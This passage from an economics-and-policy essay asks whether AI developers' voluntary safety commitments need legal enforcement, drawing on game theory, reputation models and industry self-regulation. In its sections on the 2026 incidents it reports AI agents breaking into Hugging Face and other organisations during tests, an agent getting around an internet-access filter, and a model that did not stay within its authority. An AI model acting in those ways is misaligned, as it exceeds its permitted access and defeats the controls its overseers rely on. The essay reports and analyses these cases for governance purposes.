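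Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself, not the company. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic, thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

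Karnofsky's explanation is only partly about rivals. He also thought the old safeguards for more capable models were out of reach. For example, protecting model weights against the best-resourced states might have meant pausing for years, and company leaders thought models might require such protection within two years. This created what he calls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, when a commitment is hard enough to keep, a developer has a reason to misread its own test results, and outsiders would find that kind of defection very hard to detect.

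He also doubts that a developer pausing alone would persuade anyone to follow. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He fears that a developer that paused amid this uncertainty would seem to be raising a false alarm.

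Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. He writes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That alone doesn't distinguish his view from the prisoner's dilemma, where a rival also takes advantage of a developer that holds back. He doesn't set out payoffs, but he may mean that these companies would rather race than have everyone slow down, since a general slowdown would leave them behind.

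Suppose, then, that the company in second place gets 1 if both companies are safe, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. It would turn down any agreement to be safe, however good the verification, because it prefers 2 to 1. A conditional clause would not change its mind either. A penalty would have to exceed 3 to make it choose safety, compared with 1 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If Karnofsky is right about even one such company, the case for a law is stronger than the simpler game suggests, but the law also needs a much larger penalty.

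### What the clauses show about the gain

The clauses are good evidence that two leading developers expect to be at a disadvantage if they are the only careful company. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But none of this measures how much a developer gains by breaking a shared commitment. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, and a clause that permits a developer to relax its safeguards doesn't show that the developer has relaxed any.

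Both companies also justify their clauses by the risk to the world and say little about lost profit. This argument has some force, because a careful developer's safeguards prevent less harm if a careless rival already offers the same dangerous capability. But it also suits a company that would make more money by dropping its safeguards, and readers can't tell from the texts alone whether risk or profit weighed more.

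Two pieces of evidence from 2026 come closer to measuring this gain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tightened its monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, which probably means that OpenAI needs roughly a fifth more computing power for the work it monitors. Computing is the company's main expense, so the saving from dropping this monitoring would be tempting.

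In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). That supports the premise that a developer loses ground by being cautious alone, although OpenAI has an interest in presenting its pause as a sacrifice. The pause is also evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override caution. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause for a significant time because of a safety framework. OpenAI did pause, at least for a while, so a developer can sometimes lose more by carrying on than it gains.

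### Developers who ask for binding rules

A company in a prisoner's dilemma has a good reason to want a law that punishes it for breaking its promise. If the law fines either developer more than 1 for breaking the promise, both keep it, so neither pays the fine and each ends up with 3 instead of 1.

Developers asked for such rules in September 2026. OpenAI reportedly supports two bipartisan proposals in Congress, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set up a federal framework and require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. A bill still in preparation would let the Secretary of Commerce test new models before release. OpenAI also called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges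 to set global rules*. It separately proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies are not at a commercial disadvantage, according to РБК-Україна. Anthropic had already written in its policy in February that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation.

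The companies could try to slow down together without a law. Dario Amodei asked the industry to do so, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google. But lawyers have warned that such coordination might count as restricting output, which American competition law forbids. Amodei proposed an exemption for cooperation on safety, though Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, thinks it is unnecessary. A statute would largely avoid the problem, because each developer would be waiting for its testers under a legal requirement rather than an agreement with competitors.

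Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, sees another motive for the leading companies' calls for stricter safety. InfoCom reports his argument that these calls could help them preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Suppose compliance costs $20m a year whatever a company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20bn and 40% for one that earns $50m. The large company may gain overall, even after paying its own compliance costs, if the rules drive the small one out of the market. In the terms of the test, the gain would be a transfer from the small company and its customers, and the cost would be real.

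It is hard to tell the leaders' motives from their public positions, because they will want a law if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or if they want to keep out competitors. A smaller company's objection is also ambiguous, since it will object to rules that are unfair to it and to fair rules if a slower race would leave it permanently behind.

The best reply to Gomez is that a self-interested company can still propose a good rule, and that a legislature can write the rule so that it gives incumbents little advantage. Anthropic's policy suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must provide safety arguments. A statute could go further and apply only to models above a set capability level, which would exempt most start-ups. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, similarly sees value in the public debate on safety but advises examining the companies'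 motives carefully.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because a threshold based on capability begins to bind a smaller company just as it becomes a serious competitor. Exempting the company then would be worse, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. OpenAI wants standards to cover both open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models like its own. That is reasonable if open models can do the same harm, but it would also burden companies that compete by giving their models away. The capture objection is therefore a reason to examine each proposed duty closely and to distrust any whose cost is mostly fixed or whose details the incumbents would write. It is a weaker reason to have no law, since relying on voluntary promises also lets the incumbents choose the rules.

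### Developers outside the law's reach

A national law can fine only developers within its jurisdiction. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China could then pull ahead, and his adviser David Sacks has made the same argument. In the games, an American developer whose foreign rival keeps racing would get 0 if the law made it develop safely and 1 if it could race too. The law would leave the American developer worse off without making its rival any safer.

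The public might still be better off. Suppose six developers each create a separate 1% chance of disaster by skipping a test, and that testing removes the risk. If none of them tests, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 6%. A law that reaches all but the foreign developer lowers it to 1%. The law would backfire only if it raised the foreign developer's risk from 1% to almost 6%, perhaps because that developer took the lead and became more reckless. Anthropic has a similar worry, that the least careful developers would set the pace, and the arithmetic can't rule it out.

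How much a foreign rival benefits depends on what the law requires. A long pause could let it take the lead. Six weeks of testing would help it less, and a duty to protect model weights might even hurt it by making American developers' models harder to steal. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including the evidence they demand, to avoid a race to the bottom. Until they do, the argument about China is strongest against making promises to stop development altogether into law, and much weaker against doing the same with promises to test models and protect their weights.

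## Whether loss of reputation deters AI developers

In the earlier example, a developer skipped the last six weeks of outside testing because it stood to gain $200m and the expected social sanction was only $90m. Those figures are hypothetical, so the premise that social sanctions are too weak needs evidence, and some evidence goes against it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved a planned release, though no law seems to have required either step.

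### Who could punish a developer

The six kinds of sanction that Posner and Rasmusen describe differ in who has to act and who pays for it.

| Sanction | How it works | Who could impose it on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The act itself hurts the offender | Nobody has to |
| Guilt | The offender feels bad, even if nobody finds out | Its own executives and engineers |
| Shame | The offender feels lowered in other people's eyes | Colleagues, friends, other researchers |
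| Informational | The act reveals something that makes others avoid the offender | Customers, investors, insurers |
| Bilateral costly | One particular person punishes, at his own expense | An outside tester or business partner |
| Multilateral costly | Many people punish, each at some expense | Staff who resign, customers who boycott, rivals who stop cooperating |

A driver on the wrong side of the road may crash, and a developer that guards its model weights badly may lose its most valuable asset to a thief. Posner and Rasmusen warn that these automatic sanctions are often too small, because the offender considers only the harm to himself. A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its weights, but it would not bear the damage if a thief used the model to attack hospitals, so it will probably spend less on protection than the public would want.

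The capacity to feel guilt can benefit the people who have it. In Posner and Rasmusen's example, a worker values a job at $40 and could also steal $30 undetected. Her employer gains $10 if she is honest and loses $20 if she steals, so he hires her only if he can tell that stealing would cost her more than $30 in guilt. A developer known for its conscientious engineers might similarly win customers who cannot check its work. But the engineers who would feel guilty may not be the people who set the release date.

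Shame works best against small temptations. Posner and Rasmusen observe that even a stranger's dirty look affects people, but only when they have little to gain from breaking the norm. Such a look would probably not stop an executive whose company stood to gain $200m.

Informational sanctions are easier to sustain because they benefit whoever imposes them. If a bank learns that a developer skipped a safety test, it may suspect that the developer also skips tests of the model's arithmetic, and switch to another developer to protect itself. Investors may wonder what else the managers are hiding. An insurer may raise the developer's premium, but only for losses the insurer would have to pay for. If the developer is not legally liable for harm to strangers, the insurer has no reason to charge more for that risk.

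The outside testers are in the best position to impose a bilateral sanction, since they know that the developer cut their work short, but they might lose their next contract if they speak out. Posner and Rasmusen describe how Corsicans overcame a similar reluctance to punish by ostracising anyone who failed to avenge an injury. Developers could likewise refuse to hire testers who kept quiet about a broken promise, but they have little reason to want outspoken testers.

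Multilateral sanctions depend on many people sharing the work of punishing, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of the Amish, whose shunning works because a shunned member cannot easily build a life elsewhere. A developer that loses some customers to a boycott can look for others. Researchers who resign may be harder to replace, because few people can do frontier research, but each of them gives up a salary by resigning.

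### What a reputation is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a company will keep its promises about quality if no court enforces them. They assume conditions that favour reputation as a deterrent. If a company cheats one customer, they assume that every customer knows by the next period and that none will again buy anything from it whose quality they cannot check before paying.

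Even then, a company cheats if its price only just covers its costs, because it makes no profit on future sales and so loses nothing when they disappear. A company keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Customers therefore have to pay more than the cost of production for a promise they can rely on. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because people trusted them with precious metals.

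Their condition needs one change for AI developers, because a developer that cheats may not get caught. Keeping the promise then pays if

gain from defecting ≤ p × q × δ/(1 − δ)

where *p* is the chance that outsiders find out, *q* is the profit the developer loses in each later period if they do, and *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now.

Suppose that a developer that breaks its promise has a 30% chance of being exposed (*p*), that exposure would cost it $100m a year (*q*), and that the annual discount factor (*δ*) is 0.95. A loss of $100m in every future year is then worth $1.9bn today, so the expected loss is 30% of that, or $570m. A developer that could gain $200m by breaking its promise would therefore keep it, even if the chance of exposure were only 11%.

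That calculation assumes that the developer will still be competing for customers decades from now. Suppose instead that each year carries a 50% chance that the market is settled for good, perhaps because one company has taken a lead that nobody can close. After that, a bad reputation would no longer reduce any company's revenue, because the winner would keep its customers regardless and the others would have none. Multiplying the discount factor of 0.95 by the 50% chance that competition continues gives an effective factor of 0.475, which lowers the limit from $570m to about $27m. Even if exposure were certain, the limit would be only about $90m, so a law that only forced developers to disclose their tests would not deter this developer.

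If the developer would gain $200m by breaking its promise, it stops keeping the promise once it puts the yearly chance of the race ending above roughly 8.5%. Many people at frontier developers talk as if the race will end within a few years, and anyone who believes that should expect reputation to be a weak restraint.

The formula's assumption that most favors deterrence is that customers who leave never return, but they may forgive the developer. If they come back after three years, the expected loss is about $81m, again less than the gain, so the threat of losing them is a much weaker deterrent.

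Reputation also restrains some developers more than others. A company that charges well above its running costs for a trusted model has a lot to lose. One that sells access at cost, or gives its weights away, may have almost nothing at stake in Klein and Leffler's sense. But even a company that is losing money today can have a valuable reputation if it expects that reputation to bring large profits later.

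### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers stop buying from a company that sold them bad goods. But if a developer skips testing whether its AI model can help someone make biological weapons, the model does not become worse at drafting a bank's letters, so the bank has little selfish reason to stop buying from the developer.

Economists have used share prices to measure how much reputation companies lose for different kinds of misconduct. In an event study, they compare the movement of a company's share price just after bad news with the movement they would expect from the market as a whole. They then subtract fines, damages and clean-up costs from the unexpected fall in the company's value. The remainder is the reputational loss, which arises because investors expect the company to sell less or pay more to borrow. If a company's value falls by $50m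 on news of a chemical spill, and it will have to pay $48m in fines and clean-up, it has lost about $2m in reputation.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke environmental laws. They collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same name by the asset manager Mirova, and found documented fines for 148 of them. They measured share prices over two days around the first press report. The companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that legal penalties are the main discipline on companies and that reputation has little effect.

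Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant loss of reputation on average.

The results for companies that deceive investors are very different. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5m per company. Estimated losses from damaged reputation were more than 7.5 times all legal and regulatory penalties combined.

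The most likely explanation is that people punish a company when they expect it to harm them too. A lender who learns that a borrower falsified its accounts has to worry about his own loan, while a builder who buys steel from a polluting mill gets the same steel as before. By this reasoning, a developer would lose a lot of business for exaggerating what its model can do, but little for skipping a test for dangers to people who aren't its customers.

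Some AI failures can harm both customers and other people. An agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might break into a stranger's computers one month and damage a customer's files the next. Customers therefore have good reason to care about such failures even when the first victim is someone else. They have less reason to care whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, although that could do far more harm.

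Event studies cover listed companies whose misconduct became public, so they cannot show how many violations nobody discovered. Findings about polluters also may not apply to AI developers, which, unlike most polluters, depend on a few hundred scarce specialists who could work for a competitor. The environmental results still suggest that investors would do little to discipline developers without help from the law. Investors in polluting companies seem to have reacted mainly to the expected legal costs, so without a law they might hardly have reacted at all.

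*Social Norms as a Substitute for Law* (Druzin, 2016) proposes that legislators look at how often the same parties deal with each other, a rougher test that doesn't require share prices. Where the parties meet repeatedly and can monitor one another, as in long-term contracts and employment, the state can try scaling back regulation and reintroduce it if the results are poor. In large groups of strangers, social norms are too weak, so the state has to make and enforce the rules.

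A developer deals with its business customers every month and with its few leading rivals constantly, but it may never deal with most of the people a disaster would hurt. Druzin's criterion therefore supports leaving promises about a model's usefulness to the market and using law to address dangers to outsiders, much as the event studies do. He adds that repeated dealing makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it or ensure that the result is fair.

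When a voluntary scheme lacks only monitoring, Druzin prefers a lighter remedy than compulsion. He imagines a town whose neighbourhood watch is failing because newcomers don't take part and nobody can tell who does. The local government could set up a public register of participants and leave enforcement to the neighbours. A public register of completed safety tests would work the same way, but only if its readers had a reason to act on it.

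### What companies showed of their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their commitments. The study covered the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

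The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. The results for single indicators reveal more than the averages:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
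| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk on the list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Few showed that they had taken the steps that mainly protect people other than their customers. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if companies responded mainly to pressure from customers, though some of the differences have other causes.

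The clearest case is security, where eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) A company may have strong security and withhold the details to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for every security indicator, at least one company published something.

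Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secret reward programs are unlikely to explain these low scores, because companies need to publicize a reward for it to attract reports. The average on watermarks was high, at 92.2%, partly because companies that make no images or sound pass automatically. Among the eight companies that make either, the average was 83.9%.

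The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, an even wider gap.

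This may be a sign that leading developers hold one another to a higher standard, as one would expect in a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The Forum has published guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also among the richest companies on the list and among those building the most advanced models, so they have more safety work to report and more people to write about it.

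The study's main limit is that it scores public disclosure, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise in private. A point doesn't prove much either, since Meta got credit for working with child protection groups even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether a company would have behaved the same way without promising anything.

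For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the original seven signatories directly, and six replied, so her evidence also came from the companies. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting.

Neither assessment measured whether anyone punished the companies with poor records. Still, if customers and investors cared a great deal about these promises, companies would have a strong incentive to show they had kept them. By the end of 2024, nine of the sixteen companies had published evidence for no more than half of the indicators, which would be surprising if appearing to break a promise carried a large penalty.

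### Breach, revision and silence

Assessments from 2026 are harsher but less systematic. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI, including US medical device regulation and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He sets three conditions for accountability: others can see what a company did, a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that body can impose consequences. He judges that medical device regulation meets all three and that the voluntary commitments meet none.

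Rost gives two examples. Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025 in ways that outside observers said weakened it, and no external body could object. OpenAI dissolved a team working on the control of very advanced AI in 2024, senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism was triggered. He acknowledges that these are one person's ratings, and he does not check compliance with each promise. He also counts only consequences imposed by an official or similar body. The researchers' departures were themselves a social sanction, so the OpenAI example shows at least some of the pressure that his rating leaves out.

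*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, but it doesn't list the cases. The claim also groups retreating from a promise with finding a way around it, and outsiders are not equally able to punish the two.

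A developer *breaches* a commitment if it fails to do what the commitment currently requires, for example by releasing a model before a promised test. Outsiders who find out have a clear reason to think less of the developer, but they may well not find out. A developer *revises* a commitment if it openly changes what it has promised, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Everyone can see a revision, but customers may not agree that it is wrong, especially if the developer reserved the right to make changes and gives plausible reasons.

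Silence is the hardest to punish, because a developer that publishes nothing about insider threats may have a good programme or none at all. A company with a good programme would in theory want to say so, which should lead customers to assume the worst of those that don't, but companies can also have legitimate reasons to keep security measures secret. Fifteen of the sixteen companies Wang and colleagues studied had published nothing adequate on this point, so a customer who refused to deal with silent companies would have had only one of the sixteen left as a supplier.

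Most of the evidence that developers fall short of their promises concerns weakened policies and missing reports, not all of which are broken promises. The rarity of proven breaches is not very reassuring, because a developer that expects trouble keeping a promise can revise it first, and one that has broken a promise can say nothing.

### After the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the leading developers had failures too public for them to keep quiet about. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

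At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The disclosure came more than three months after the first of the tests. In OpenAI's case, the victim went public before the developer knew what its agents had done.

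Both cases show how outsiders react when a developer visibly harms someone who is not its customer. Neither developer necessarily broke a commitment, since a company can keep its promises and still have an accident. If reputation is a strong deterrent, the developers should have lost customers, staff or investment.

OpenAI's customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. The Business Times put its annual revenue rate at more than $40bn in August, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Axios put it near $70bn at the end of September, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), though that figure comes from unnamed sources and may be too high. OpenAI also released a much stronger model between the two reports, so it might have grown even faster without the incident. But managers are unlikely to be deterred by a boycott if they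 can't see its effect on revenue.

Investors do not seem to have been put off either. By late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, up from $852bn in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This was only an asking price, but OpenAI would hardly have asked for so much if it had expected investors to punish it.

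The evidence on staff is weaker. NDTV reported in September that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. This is a serious accusation from an insider, but it concerned the technology as a whole, so his resignation cannot count as a penalty for one company's accident. A few resignations would matter more if the developer could not replace the people who left, but outsiders can rarely judge that.

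Officials reacted more visibly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the leading developers. Both are government inquiries, so neither is a social sanction.

This pattern resembles the findings of the environmental studies, in which companies that harmed strangers lost little beyond their legal penalties. However, two months of news coverage is far weaker evidence than hundreds of share-price movements, and some business customers may be waiting for their contracts to expire before leaving.

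### Pauses that no law seems to have required

The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves is that two of them paused some training in the same months. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

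OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a filter meant to limit its internet access. The company paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

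These decisions were probably expensive. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the September pause, and a company that shelves a finished model gives up the revenue from it. Even Rost, a harsh critic of voluntary commitments, accepts that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own test results. These cases are evidence against the claim that only a legal penalty can make a developer hold back.

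It is less clear that fear for its reputation explains OpenAI's restraint. A business that gives an agent access to its files needs the agent to stay within its instructions, and would soon notice if it didn't. A release would therefore have exposed the flaw to customers who could punish OpenAI for it. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works best when, as here, the customer is the likely victim and detection is quick. The shelved release is thus weak evidence of what a developer would do with a model that served its customers perfectly but endangered strangers.

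The developers may also have acted partly out of concern about the danger itself. Agents that escape their tests can damage the developer's own systems, and some of the people who ordered the pauses presumably believed what they said about the risks. Such motives are valuable because they can work even when no outsider knows about the problem. But they vary between companies, and a change of management could weaken them.

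Pressure from officials may also explain the pauses. ARI reports that in June the federal government effectively limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes the result as a licensing scheme in all but name. A developer that had recently experienced this, and was now under investigation by a senator, might pause in September to avoid harsher government action, even if no statute required it. If so, the pauses are partly a result of the threat of state action, and customers, staff and investors would achieve less alone than the pauses suggest.

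OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It did not name an outside body that would have to agree, so OpenAI would decide when the danger had passed, even though it was losing ground to competitors while it waited.

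## How voluntary programmes are made to hold, and how they have fared in other industries

OpenAI could have promised in September to resume training only once an outside body agreed it was safe. That commitment would still have been voluntary, but harder to drop quietly. Before a legislature makes weak promises binding, it should ask whether the industry could make stronger ones. Two American industries have tried to make stronger promises, each after a disaster. Chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

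### How a programme can discipline its members

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems for voluntary programmes. The first is adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join because membership makes them look like everyone else. The second is moral hazard, in which a company joins and then stops trying because outsiders already give it credit. The third is free riding, in which companies stay out but still benefit from the better reputation that members' efforts create.

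Precise terms make it harder for a company to join a voluntary programme and do nothing. Responsible Care's pollution code asked for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A promise to cut toxic releases by 5% a year would have left less room for that. A promise to give outside testers six weeks with every new AI model is easier to check than a promise to test each model thoroughly.

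Somebody still has to do the checking. Effective programmes have clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and some source of outside pressure, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

A programme can also expel members that fail to comply, but expulsion hurts a company only if it benefits from membership. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that companies can enjoy much of what an association achieves, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. King and Lenox observe that competition law also often restricts how far members of an industry can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement.

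Governments can make membership more valuable by reserving benefits for members. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme offered participants less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits (Innes and Sam, 2008). *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes similar rewards for AI developers, including priority in federal procurement and a tax credit for customers who buy certified systems.

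The threat of losing a benefit can deter a developer much as a fine does. In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $220m to deter a developer with a 50% chance of being caught. Losing a year's benefits worth more than $220m would deter it equally well. A fine that deters everybody costs the state only enforcement, but a tax credit of that size goes to every developer that complies, so six developers would cost taxpayers over $1.3bn a year. Procurement is cheaper because the government gets a product for its money, but the threat of losing government contracts won't deter a developer that doesn't want them.

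To support his case, Arbel cites a federal workplace safety programme whose participants have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. That figure is weak evidence, since the safest workplaces have the most reason to apply.

### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analyse a source of pressure that costs the state very little: the prospect of a law. A polluter in their model can accept a voluntary agreement or refuse it and risk legislation. Refusing has an expected cost of

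probability of legislation × cost of complying with it

and the company will accept voluntary measures that cost it no more than that.

Suppose a testing law would cost a developer $100m, and the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will pass it. Refusing to promise anything then costs the developer $40m on average, so it will agree to measures that cost $35m but not to ones that cost $50m. The government can get the developer to spend at most $40m, and will get less if it negotiates badly.

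A developer's promise to spend $40m on precautions may still be a good deal for the public. If the developer starts with the most useful precautions, that $40m might remove 60% of the risk. Waiting for a law that would remove all of the risk, but has a 40% chance of passing, would remove 40% on average. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a working paper by Segerson and Miceli, concludes that with a single company some agreement always benefits both sides, because voluntary measures can be more flexible and cheaper to administer. The company generally agrees to cut more pollution when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but this is not guaranteed.

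A government that rules out legislation therefore weakens the promises it collects. If the developer sees no chance of a law, it will agree only to what it would have done anyway or what its customers and staff demand. The threat of a law also has to last after the developer signs, because the developer can recalculate when it has to pay for the precautions. If the chance of a law has fallen from 40% to 10% by then, the threat justifies spending only $10m of the $40m the developer promised.

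Something like this may have happened in the United States, where the signatories of the 2023 commitments expected regulation to follow. By April 2026, Arbel saw little organised political appetite for mandates and cited a White House plan of July 2025 that called for curbing state regulation as well. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that the implicit threat of government action keeps such promises from being just for show, but only if governments and the public pay attention. His example is Google, which pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Developers have loosened their safety frameworks over the same period, as the model would predict, although a faster race would have had the same effect.

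The threat of legislation has probably grown since the agent incidents of summer 2026, with bills in Congress and a Senate investigation. The accord's remark that codifying its steps "may make sense" keeps the possibility open, though barely. No President can eliminate the threat alone, because Congress, the states and foreign governments can all pass laws.

Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely. Suppose the developer spends $15m on lobbying and cuts the chance of a law from 40% to 20%. Its expected cost is then $15m plus $20m, which is $5m less than keeping a $40m promise. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies non-binding agreements where lobbying shapes the legislation, and finds that they are never socially optimal but are more efficient than the legislation. This is a reason to take a voluntary agreement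 seriously when the likely alternative is a law that the industry has already weakened.

The model also assumes that the company dislikes the law. A developer that wants a law because it would bind its rivals or burden them more has no reason to make promises to avoid it. The threat of a law works on the companies that would lose most from it, which may well include the least careful ones.

### When the threat falls on a whole industry

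Legislators usually threaten an industry, and a company can then hope that others will do enough to keep the law away. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show the effect with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns 100, and cutting emissions lowers its profit by the square of the cut. The regulator wants total emissions of 16. If the firms don't get there voluntarily, it will impose a tax of 4 a unit, under which each firm would cut its emissions to 8 and keep a profit of 64. These are the profits of firm A and then firm B:

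| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| A stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If A takes part, B does better to stay out and earn 100. If A stays out, B does better to make the whole cut itself and earn 84 than to stay out too and earn 64. So one firm makes the whole cut, the other free-rides, and the industry meets its target. But the two firms earn 184 between them, less than the 192 they would have earned by sharing the cut.

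A stricter target makes the agreement more fragile. If the regulator wants emissions of 12, a firm acting alone would have to cut its emissions from 10 to 2 and would earn 36, the same as under the tax. It therefore has no reason to act alone, and the agreement may never start.

Dawson and Segerson conclude that a voluntary programme can survive free-riding. That is reasonable for pollution, where one factory's extra cuts make up for another's missing ones. But extra testing by one AI developer doesn't make a rival's untested model any safer. Partial participation, the normal outcome in Dawson and Segerson's general model, could leave the most dangerous developer outside the programme. A legislature that threatens AI developers with regulation should therefore aim the threat at each company separately, for instance with a bill that would bind only those that refuse to join a programme or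 fail its inspections.

### Responsible Care

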